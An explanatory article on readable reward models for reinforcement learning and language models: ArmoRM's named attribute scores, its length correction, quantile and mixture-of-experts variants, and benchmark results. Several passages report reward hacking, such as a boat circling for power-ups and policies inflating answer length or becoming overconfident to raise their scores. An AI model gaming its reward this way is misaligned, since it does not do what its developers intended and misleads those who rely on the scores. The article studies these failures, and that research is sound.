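# Reward models built to be readable: named attributes, decision trees and reward machines

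## What a reward model is, and what it means to build a readable one

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to a state of the world, an action or a piece of text. In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, the reward function scores what it did, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The system being trained, which chooses actions or writes responses, is called the policy. A reward model is a reward function learned from data, usually from people's judgements about which behaviour is better. Most reward models are large neural networks that output a single number with no indication of what earned it. A smaller line of research builds rewards from parts that a person can inspect, such as named scores, written criteria, sparse features, decision trees and finite-state machines.

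### Rewards in control tasks

Many of the early applications were control problems, in which a robot, a game character or a simulated aircraft acts over many time steps. At each step the environment is in some state (say, the position and speed of everything that matters), the policy picks an action, and a new state follows. The reward function takes the old state, the action and the new state and returns a number. The sum of these numbers over an episode is the return. Usually later rewards count for less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

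return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

An episode with rewards of 0, 0 and then 10 has a return of 8.1 if the discount factor γ is 0.9. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return. In this setup, the reward is the only part of training that reflects what the designers want, so if no term in the reward depends on scratched paint, nothing in training discourages scratches.

Writing such a rule by hand is hard, so researchers often learn it from comparisons. A person watches two trajectories (step-by-step records of what the agent did) and picks the better one. The two trajectories and the person's choice form a preference pair. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which people found comparisons easier than absolute scores and made them more consistently. The learning algorithm then has to infer a reward for each step from these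 judgements of whole trajectories.

### Rewards for language models

When the policy is a language model, the reward model usually scores a whole response at once. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic pipeline in three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. Developers now combine this with other methods, including reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Learned reward models matter most for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or helpfulness.

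A reward model is usually built from an existing language model. Engineers replace the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with a head, a small output layer that turns the model's internal state into a score. As *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes, the network processes the prompt followed by the response, and the head takes the internal state at the last token. An ordinary scalar head then computes one weighted sum of that state. The sum is simple arithmetic, but it is hard to interpret because it combines thousands of quantities that have no names.

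To fit the score to preference pairs, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If response A has reward 2.0 and response B has reward 0.5, the model's probability that an annotator prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82. Training adjusts the network to make the labels people gave more probable. If the annotator chose A, the penalty on this pair is −ln 0.82, about 0.2. If the annotator chose B, the penalty is −ln 0.18, about 1.7, and the network changes more. The same formula applies in control tasks, with each trajectory's summed reward in place of r.

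The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give 0.82. Preference data therefore determine a reward only up to an added constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes this point central to its analysis. A score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself, and comparing it with the score of an answer to a different prompt is not much more informative.

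Developers commonly use a trained reward model in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and developers may show the highest-scoring response to the user or fine-tune the policy on it. In reinforcement learning, the policy's weights are updated to increase the reward, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between them, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the drift penalty. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still train different policies.

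### What one number hides

Suppose a reward model has learned to score a response as its quality plus one point for every 100 tokens. Response A has quality 3.0 and 100 tokens, so it scores 4.0. Response B has quality 2.0 and 250 tokens, so it scores 4.5. The worse response gets the higher score, with a Bradley-Terry probability of 0.62 of being preferred. An engineer who sees only 4.0 and 4.5 has no reason to suspect a problem. Testing the model on fresh preference pairs may not help much, because if people in the dataset tended to prefer longer answers, the length bonus will often raise the score of the response they preferred. Wang and colleagues give a similar example, in which anyone could spot the problem if a score visibly came 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length.

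Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found something close to this in *A Long Way to Go*, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, which is small and old by now. They trained one reward model on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of long answers to questions. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the human label only 55.7% of the time. The reward model matched it 61.5% of the time, yet its scores for eight answers to the same prompt correlated with length at 0.72 on average. Training a policy against it raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230. The reward rose by 0.82, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so about 2% of the gain came from something other than length.

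Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded the policy only for coming close to a target length. That policy beat the untrained one in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. (Language models judged these comparisons, and may themselves favor long answers.) On technical questions from Stack Exchange, however, over half the reward gain remained after controlling for length. They found the problem by sorting outputs into bins by length, which means that they already suspected length. This matters for readability because a reward model that outputs a single number gives no hint about which attribute to check.

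Newer reward models are still biased by length, and some now penalise long answers instead of favouring them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school-level maths questions, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded answers averaged 477 words and the concise ones 171. A sound reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or padded, but none of the five did. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several recent ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, scored long answers lower, sometimes below concise wrong ones.

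Reward hacking is when a policy scores highly on the reward without doing what its designers wanted. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups and ignored the race. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward (the one used in training) hackable with respect to the true reward if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Its example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen is not hackable, because it never reverses a true ranking. But if all policies are allowed,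 including those that choose at random, two rewards can avoid hackability only when they rank every policy alike or when one of them is constant.

That definition is strict because it counts all possible reversals, even those that training would never reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical threshold, under which reward hacking occurs when the optimised policy earns less true reward than a baseline policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic task.

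The attic-only reward is also about as readable as a reward can be, yet it is hackable. A readable reward can still be wrong, but someone can notice the mistake, in this case the missing kitchen, before the robot trains.

Engineers can patch the faults they know about in an unreadable reward. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length from a current reward model's score while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy. The answers got shorter, but the policy also began to express more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell, though its multiple-choice accuracy held. Neither shift appeared in training without the penalty. They call this reward bias substitution, in which optimisation pressure moves from the feature that the engineers suppressed to others that tend to occur with it. Their argument covers any reward that ends in a single number, including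 rewards computed from written criteria, so a readable design does not prevent the problem, though it may show which other features still raise the score.

### Built to be readable, or explained afterwards

A reward is readable by construction if it is computed through parts that a person can inspect, so that nobody needs a separate method to explain it. If a model's builders did not design it to be readable, people can use post hoc methods after training to find out what its reward depends on. These methods include measuring how much each input feature matters and altering inputs to see how the score changes.

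*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for building a readable model instead of explaining an unreadable one. An explanation usually means a second model that approximates the original. If it matched the original everywhere, the original would be unnecessary, so it must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases misleads on the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. Engineers who want to fix a fault also have two models to debug instead of one.

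Even an explanation that matches all of a model's outputs may be wrong about how the model computes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model relied on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race, and COMPAS may well use only those. The same mistake could happen with a reward model. If polite answers happen to be longer, an explanation based on politeness could predict the scores very well even though the network responds to length.

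Rudin writes about courts, hospitals and power grids. The faithfulness problem is probably worse with rewards, because training searches for behaviour that scores highly and may end up far from the examples on which anyone checked the explanation.

Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate. A three-rule list based on age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, which uses 130-odd factors. In a project on New York's electricity grid, the results of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and reading the models and repairing the data brought larger gains. This evidence is persuasive, but it mostly covers structured data with meaningful features, unlike raw text. Whether readable reward models for language models are less accurate still has to be measured. Rudin also concedes that readable models take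 more computation, more analyst time and more knowledge of the domain.

"Readable" can mean two things that people tend to conflate. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can hold all of it in mind and work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A weighted sum of 500 well-named scores is decomposable but too large to simulate, while a weighted sum of three unnamed quantities is easy to simulate but not decomposable, because its parts have no intuitive meaning. The ordinary scalar head has neither property, even though it is linear, because it has thousands of unnamed inputs.

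Lipton does not treat every linear model or decision tree as readable. A tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 leaves, and although following one input through it takes only ten steps, no one will read the whole tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which applies Lipton's categories to current models, limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

A part's name can also suggest more than the part tells us. Lipton notes that the weight on flu vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system. The meaning of a weight on "verbosity" in a reward presumably also depends on which other scores are in the sum. Lipton does not dismiss post hoc explanation, which does not reduce predictive power, but he warns that it can produce plausible but false stories.

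### Three questions to ask of any design

The readability of a reward depends partly on whether people can understand its inputs. An aircraft's altitude in metres is easy to understand. A "helpfulness" score is harder to judge because, although the word is familiar, a neural network produced the number, and the name is only as trustworthy as the evidence that the network measures helpfulness. The last step of a reward calculation can therefore be transparent even when everything before it is opaque.

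Lipton's distinction matters when judging whether the rule that combines the attributes is understandable. A short sum or a small tree lets a reader work out the reward by hand and see what would change it. If the weights vary with the prompt, the reader also has to understand how they vary.

In a readable reward model, a person can follow how the reward depends on history. The standard reward function in control tasks depends only on the current step. A robot that should collect a key and then go to a door deserves a reward at the door only if it has been to the key first. If the state does not record that fact, no rule about the current step can reward the robot correctly. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Abel and colleagues that memoryless rewards cannot express every possible ordering of policies or trajectories. A neural network with memory can handle the key and the door,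 but it stores the past as a list of unnamed numbers. The problem mostly disappears when a reward model scores a single reply from a language model, because its input is the entire text.

Attribute-based rewards, such as the ArmoRM model of Wang and colleagues, combine named scores with explicit weights, but a neural network produces each score, and they have no explicit record of past events. Reward trees, which Bewley and colleagues grow from preference pairs, apply a series of threshold tests to the measured features of each time step. The tests lead to one of about twenty leaves, each with a fixed reward, and the tree keeps no record of anything the features leave out. Reward machines are finite-state machines that give rewards as named events move them between states. Their current state records the relevant history, and a person can follow it as long as the detector identifies those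 events correctly.

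## Language-model rewards with a separate score for each attribute

An attribute-based reward model gives a response several named scores, such as helpfulness, correctness and safety, and combines them into one reward. ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), which Wang and colleagues released in 2024, is a useful example because they documented every stage and later models reuse its components. An absolute rating is a score for a single response, rather than a choice between two.

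Many preference datasets started out as absolute ratings. In UltraFeedback, for example, GPT-4 rated responses on several attributes, and developers later converted the ratings into preference pairs by labeling the higher-rated response as preferred. This conversion loses information, since a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. To keep this information, Wang and colleagues trained on the ratings themselves.

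### How ArmoRM computes a reward

ArmoRM's backbone, the large network that turns text into numbers, is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It processes the prompt x followed by the response y. ArmoRM takes the internal state at the last token, a long list of numbers h(x, y), and 19 linear heads each compute a weighted sum of that list:

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · h(x, y), for i = 1 to 19

Wang and colleagues fitted the weights wᵢ by regression, which means finding the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible:

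minimise the sum of (wᵢ · h(x, y) − ratingᵢ)² over all rated responses and attributes

The ratings came from eight datasets. HelpSteer supplied helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. UltraFeedback supplied an overall score, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and a second helpfulness rating. Five more attributes describe code, one is a yes-or-no judgement of safety, and three are general quality scores. The eighth dataset, a small set of maths problems, shares UltraFeedback's instruction-following head. The ratings were on different scales, so the team converted them all to run from 0 to 1. No response has all 19 ratings, and the regression skips the missing ones.

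The two helpfulness heads stayed separate because about 200 American annotators rated HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback, following different instructions. Keeping them separate is sensible, but anyone who wants to know how much helpfulness counts has to add two weights for slightly different things.

ArmoRM's backbone came from an already trained Bradley-Terry reward model and stayed frozen while the heads were trained. The heads can therefore only detect qualities that the backbone already encodes linearly. Freezing the backbone also meant that training the heads took very little compute, and the regression ran on a CPU.

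A gating network, or gate, then sets the weight of each rating. Its only input is the backbone's internal state at the last token of the prompt, before the response begins. It has three hidden layers and ends in a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers zᵢ into non-negative weights that sum to 1:

gᵢ(x) = exp(zᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x))

The reward is the weighted average of the ratings, where r′ᵢ stands for rating i after a correction for length:

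R(x, y) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · r′ᵢ(x, y)

Wang and colleagues let the weights vary because different prompts call for different priorities. Suppose someone asks how to make a poison, and a full answer gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while a refusal gets 0.2 and 1.0. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, the full answer scores higher, 0.69 to 0.44, but with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the refusal does, 0.84 to 0.34. On a maths question, though, such a heavy weight on safety would leave little weight for correctness.

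The gate learned its weights from ten preference datasets through the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference between the two rewards multiplied by a scale factor β. The rewards of two decent responses may differ by only 0.01, which the formula without β would turn into a probability barely above one half. With β at its starting value of 100, the same gap gives 0.73. Training adjusted only β and the gate, and it favoured whatever weights best predicted the preference labels, whether or not they make sense to a reader.

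Because the gate takes only the prompt as input, two answers to the same prompt always get the same weights. The difference between their rewards is therefore exactly the sum of one contribution per attribute, which is the attribute's weight times the difference in its rating. If the gate also took the response as input, an answer could change the weights used to score it, and this formula would no longer hold.

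### The length correction

Most of the 19 ratings correlated strongly with verbosity. The gate could not fix this, because its weights are never negative, and an average of ratings that all favour long answers will favour long answers too. So Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r(verbosity)

They set each penalty λᵢ so that the corrected rating has zero rank correlation with verbosity over the responses in UltraFeedback. Rank correlation compares only the order of the responses. It is 1 if sorting them by verbosity and by rating gives the same order, and 0 if more verbose responses have no overall tendency to rank higher or lower in rating.

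For example, the gate might give a prompt weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, with a penalty of 0.5 on helpfulness and none on safety.

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Verbosity | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.445 |
| Response B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.585 |

Before the correction, A leads by 0.07. The correction lowers A's helpfulness from 0.7 to 0.25 (0.7 − 0.5 × 0.9) and B's from 0.6 to 0.45, so B now leads by 0.14. The corrected reward expands to 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety − 0.35 × verbosity. A gains 0.07 on B from helpfulness but loses 0.21 from verbosity. An engineer can see that A lost because of its verbosity, and may well disagree with the result.

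Nobody had planted this fault. The designers found it by reading the reward model's parts, specifically how the named ratings varied with the verbosity rating, and corrected it without retraining the backbone. They did not then train a policy, so their paper does not show whether the correction produces better answers.

Zero correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback does not guarantee zero correlation on other data, because each penalty is a single number that cancels an average tendency. Suppose the helpfulness rating rises by 0.5 for each unit of verbosity in UltraFeedback, so a penalty of 0.5 cancels the rise. On maths problems that need many steps, the rating might rise by 0.8 per unit, leaving a length bonus of 0.3 per unit after the penalty. On questions that need a one-line answer, it might rise by only 0.1, so the corrected rating would fall by 0.4 per unit.

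Even on UltraFeedback, the final reward may still favour long answers. The correction works on each attribute separately and over all prompts together, while the gate's weights change from prompt to prompt. If the gate puts most weight on helpfulness for the prompts where the corrected rating still rises with verbosity, the bias returns. A policy in training can also move away from the kind of text in UltraFeedback. It can exploit the penalty too, since in the example cutting verbosity by 0.1 offsets a loss of up to 0.05 in helpfulness. Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models penalize long correct answers, which suggests that overcorrection is a realistic worry.

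RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models judge content or presentation, gives some indirect evidence about ArmoRM's length correction. The better answer has the more impressive style in easy pairs, the two styles match in normal pairs, and the worse answer has the more impressive style in hard pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which compares its new scalar reward models with older models, reports that ArmoRM's accuracy is 80.4% on easy pairs, 71.5% on normal pairs and 55.8% on hard pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Six of the eight other older models lost more accuracy between easy and hard pairs. Style includes formatting as well as length, so this isn't a clean test of the correction, but presentation evidently still affects ArmoRM's scores a lot.

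The weights can look strange. On the web page for the released model, Wang and colleagues show the three final coefficients that are largest in magnitude for the question "What are some synonyms for the word 'beautiful'?" They are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity (negative because of the subtraction) and 0.079 for instruction-following. Nobody deliberately set the weight on code complexity, and the page doesn't explain or correct it.

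The code-complexity head was trained on ratings of programs, so it is unclear what its output means for a list of adjectives. The gate presumably gives it a large weight because it happened to help predict preferences on similar prompts. A large coefficient affects a comparison only when the two responses differ on that rating, so the code weight may have done no harm. But a reader who took the label literally would conclude that ArmoRM rewards complicated code in answers about vocabulary. The HelpSteer heads look more sensible on the same example. They predict 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the annotators gave 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2.

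### Did the named scores make it more accurate?

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first general test of reward models for language models. Each test item has a prompt with a better and a worse response, and a reward model is correct if it scores the better one higher. ArmoRM scored 89.0 overall, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone. A reward model built on the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4, over 40 times as large as ArmoRM, scored 89.3.

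| Category | Bradley-Terry backbone | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Prior Sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 |

Extra training data could explain much of ArmoRM's gain over its backbone, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence for their design. The heads were trained on nearly 600,000 rated examples and the gate on about a million preference pairs. ArmoRM gained 10.9 points on Reasoning, which covers subjects such as coding, and the gate's data included 50,000 pairs about code and 80,000 from a dataset of step-by-step maths solutions. The backbone may already have been trained on some of this data, since *Skywork-Reward-V2* traces both models to the same pool of preference data.

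A fair test of whether the separate ratings improve accuracy would be to train an ordinary scalar head on the same frozen backbone with the same ten preference datasets. If that head also reached 89, the ratings would have added nothing. Wang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

There is another possible explanation that has nothing to do with the names. For any one prompt, a weighted sum of linear heads is itself a linear head:

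R(x, y) = v(x) · h(x, y), where v(x) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · (wᵢ − λᵢ · w(verbosity))

An ordinary reward model uses the same v for every prompt, but ArmoRM's v changes with the prompt. This flexibility might raise accuracy even if the 19 heads didn't measure any particular attributes. Someone could test this by training the gate on the same pairs with 19 arbitrary, unnamed heads. The published evidence shows that a model with named scores can be at least as accurate as the scalar model it was built from, but we can't tell from it whether naming the scores helped.

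### Other ways to combine the scores

The simplest alternative to a gate is to fix the weights in advance. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) gives the reward models built on HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's successor to HelpSteer, as an example. Fixed weights are much easier to read, because one short list covers every prompt. ArmoRM's weights are also visible, but only for one prompt at a time, and nobody can predict the next prompt's weights by looking at the gate's three hidden layers.

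It is hard to say how much fixed weights reduce accuracy. The Nemotron-4 model that scored slightly higher than ArmoRM on RewardBench was a HelpSteer2 model, and a 70-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model scored 86.3, but both differ from ArmoRM in size and training data as well as in how they combine scores. NVIDIA later reached 94.1 with a 70-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 data using a mixture of regression and Bradley-Terry training. The training method therefore matters too, which makes combination rules even harder to compare.

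An even simpler rule adds the scores with equal weights. *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to train a language model to write the questions that a good peer reviewer would ask about a research paper. Experts marked 572 questions yes or no on three criteria: effort (answering the question takes real thought), evidence (it points to specific results or claims in the paper) and grounding (it is specific to this paper and couldn't apply to almost any other). The team trained a separate head for each criterion on top of a frozen 20-billion-parameter model, gpt-oss-20b. Each head outputs 0 or 1, and the reward is the sum of the three outputs.

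This is about as readable as a combination of scores can be. A reward of 2 means the question met two of the three criteria, and the heads show which two. But the reward is coarse, because a question that narrowly fails a criterion gets the same 0 for it as one that fails completely.

The heads agreed with the experts 70% of the time on effort, 76% on evidence and 70% on grounding, an average of 72%. GPT-5, prompted to make the same judgements, averaged 53%. But only about 29% of questions showed effort, 18% evidence and 29% grounding, averaged over the four sources of questions (human reviewers and three language models). If the test questions had the same mix, a model that always answered no would have agreed with the experts about 75% of the time, so agreement alone doesn't establish that the heads learned much.

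Sharma and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B, against the summed reward. Its average total rose from 0.28 to 0.55 out of 3. The gain came from effort, which rose from 0.05 to 0.23, and grounding, which rose from 0.09 to 0.20, while evidence slipped from 0.13 to 0.12. The team had not planted this weakness and reports no change to the reward in response.

Those figures all come from the reward model used in training. Human experts gave the trained model 0.13 for evidence, compared with 0.46 for real reviewers' questions. They did not rate the untrained Qwen3-32B, so their scores cannot confirm the gains in effort and grounding either.

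Dorka kept most of ArmoRM, including its backbone, its 19 attributes, its verbosity penalties and a gate that depends only on the prompt, but changed the heads. ArmoRM predicts one value for each attribute, while Dorka's Quantile Reward Model (QRM) predicts a range. A quantile is a value below which a given share of ratings falls, so if QRM puts the 0.9 quantile of helpfulness at 0.8, it predicts that nine ratings in ten will be below 0.8. QRM has 19 heads per attribute, for the quantiles from 0.05 to 0.95. Their training penalises errors unevenly. For the 0.9 quantile, a prediction that is too low gets nine times the penalty of one that is too high by the same amount.

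The idea is to keep track of disagreement. If half of all readers would rate an answer 0.1 and half 0.9, a single prediction of 0.5 hides this and the quantiles reveal it. The gate then combines the attributes one quantile at a time:

Q(τ) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · Qᵢ(τ)

Dorka calls the result a mixture distribution, but the formula averages quantiles, which is a different operation. If an answer is certain to get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, with equal weights, a true mixture would have half its mass at 0 and half at 1. The formula instead gives 0.5 at every quantile, the same as for an answer that is certain to get 0.5 on both. The final range therefore reflects uncertainty within each attribute but not conflict between attributes. To find the conflict, a reader has to look at the separate attributes, which QRM still provides.

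On the four main RewardBench categories, QRM averaged 91.2, ArmoRM 90.8, and their Bradley-Terry backbone 84.7. Dorka's table lists 83.6 for the backbone because it uses the older average, which includes Prior Sets. Changing the kind of head changed the average by 0.4 points, so most of the gain over the backbone must come from what QRM and ArmoRM share.

Another design, *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024), does not combine its scores in a readable way. It first sends each prompt to one of five specialised models, for tasks such as roleplay, text creation and chitchat. Each task has separate experts for different capabilities. Roleplay has six, including empathy, conversational sense and richness of content. Each expert is a light modification of the same 1.8-billion-parameter model, trained on labels from Baidu's Ernie Bot. Quan asked Ernie Bot to compare each pair of responses twice, with their order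 swapped the second time, and kept only the pairs where it chose the same response both times.

During this stage, each expert has a head that outputs a named score. Quan then removes the heads, and a small network computes the reward from the experts' joined internal states, because the capabilities may interact in ways that the individual scores do not capture. The reward is therefore not a function of the named scores. Someone could put the heads back to get a score for empathy, but changing that score would not change the reward.

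This may have helped accuracy. On roleplay, agreement with human preferences rose from 56% for the plain task model to 68% for the combined one. However, the last stage also used human preference data that the plain model had not seen, which may explain part of the gain. Quan also reports a lead of 6 to 8 percentage points over ensembles of reward models trained on the same human data, although Ernie Bot's labels gave the experts extra information in that comparison too.

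### Results on later tests

High scores on the original RewardBench are now weak evidence that a reward model will work well in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor built from mostly unpublished human prompts. In most of its six categories, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. Scores on the two versions also matched less closely for other developers' models than for models Malik and colleagues had trained, possibly because some developers had tuned their models to the old test.

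*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that ArmoRM scores 66.5 on RewardBench 2, while Skywork's own scalar model of the same size scores 84.1. Over seven benchmarks, ArmoRM averages 67.4 and the Skywork model 85.8. Even a Skywork model with 0.6 billion parameters averages 70.9. These are the Skywork developers' comparisons of their own models with older ones. ArmoRM is now well behind, but this is weak evidence against scoring attributes separately, because the Skywork models also learned from 26 million carefully filtered preference pairs and the 8-billion-parameter one starts from a newer Llama.

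How much a lower benchmark score matters depends on how the reward model is used. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-16 selection and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the selected answers. In reinforcement learning, reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, as long as the reward model and the policy came from the same base model. ArmoRM's 66.5 is within that range, so its lower score probably matters more for selecting answers than for training policies.

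A larger version of QRM, built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, does better. It ranked eighth in Malik and colleagues' table with 76.7, while Skywork's earlier scalar model on the same base scored 75.8. QRM was almost five points ahead on factual accuracy and three behind on following precise instructions. The two models' training data may differ, so a one-point gap doesn't show that named attributes improve accuracy, but this pair shows no sign that they reduce it.

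## Whether a named score measures what its name says

Benchmarks such as RewardBench check only the final reward, so a reward model can do well on them even if its "honesty" head measures something other than honesty. Researchers already rely on these names. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) used ArmoRM's heads, for qualities such as honesty, verbosity and safety, to choose the preferred responses for training a small Llama policy and to evaluate the policy afterwards. Three of the five heads used for evaluation were not used in training, so that they could represent preferences the policy had not been trained on. But if the heads partly measure the same thing, a policy can score higher on an unseen "honesty" head without becoming more honest.

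### Ratings that move together

A head learns from ratings, so it can separate two attributes only as well as the raters did. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report how closely helpfulness ratings correlate with ratings of the other attributes in two NVIDIA datasets. In the newer dataset, at least three of about 1,000 hired annotators rated each response from 0 to 4. In the original HelpSteer, whose ratings trained five of ArmoRM's heads, one annotator rated each response.

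| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between annotators, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 | 0.548 |

The agreement column shows weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A correlation of 0.943 means that correctness ratings alone account for 89% of the variation in helpfulness ratings. The typical error in predicting one from the other is about 0.4 points on the five-point scale. These ratings therefore contain very little information from which a head could learn how a correct answer differs from a helpful one. Verbosity is almost unrelated to helpfulness, so a verbosity head is more likely to measure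 something separate, although annotators agree less about verbosity.

The overlap between helpfulness and correctness scores may be real. Wang, Dong and colleagues point out that nearly all the responses in HelpSteer2 are coherent, so whether an answer helps depends largely on whether it is factually correct. The overlap could also be a halo effect, in which a rater who likes a response scores it higher on every attribute. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, warns that correlations alone can't show which explanation is right. The raw correlations between language models' scores for different traits ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, but the average was only 0.26 after a statistical model accounted for the quality of the essays. By that measure, one group of trained human raters showed almost no halo effect, and another showed about as much as the language models.

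GPT-4 supplied ArmoRM's honesty ratings, so halo effects in language models could affect them too. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), language models rated business models 12 to 13 percentage points more favourably when the prompt described them as backed by a famous investor or entrepreneur.

Overlapping scores also make weights hard to read. Wang, Dong and colleagues combined their heads into a single "goodness" score:

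goodness = 0.65 · helpfulness + 0.8 · correctness + 0.45 · coherence

These weights were chosen because they best separated the better and worse responses on RewardBench prompts. Helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.943, so swapping their weights would produce almost the same reward. On the annotators' ratings, the weighted sum of these two scores would correlate at over 0.999 with the sum after the swap. The larger weight on correctness therefore doesn't show that correctness matters more than helpfulness.

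A large weight on correctness did not reliably produce a more correct policy either. Wang, Dong and colleagues first trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama policy on pairs labelled by helpfulness alone. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 60.3% to 63.2%, which they credit to the overlap between helpfulness and correctness. When they instead used reinforcement learning with the goodness score as the reward, accuracy fell to 56.3%. They had not introduced this fault deliberately, and they report no fix. They suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the test's format, so the correctness head may not have caused the drop.

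### Ratings that come from different texts

ArmoRM's honesty ratings all come from UltraFeedback and its coherence ratings from HelpSteer, so no response in the regression has both. Each head learns whatever predicts the ratings in its own dataset. Suppose 50 of 100 responses express doubt, and 45 of those have high honesty ratings while 45 of the other 50 have low ones. A head that detects only expressions of doubt would match 90% of the ratings. It would also give a high honesty score to a false claim that begins with "I may be wrong, but". The head would match fewer ratings if the dataset had enough confident true claims and hedged false ones, but it may contain few of either.

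### Information that leaks through a score

A score can be accurate for its own attribute and still carry information about something else. Researchers call this concept leakage and have studied it mainly in concept bottleneck models. These neural networks first predict named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then use those predictions to predict a label, such as the bird's species. ArmoRM has much the same structure, with attributes as the concepts and the preference as the label.

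Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They removed every 4 and 5 from a dataset and trained a network to output two scores, the probabilities that a digit is a 4 and that it is a 5. The correct label for both was always no. They then froze that network and trained a second one to predict from the two scores whether each digit was odd or even. With the true labels, the second network could only have guessed, with 50% accuracy, but with the scores it reached 69%.

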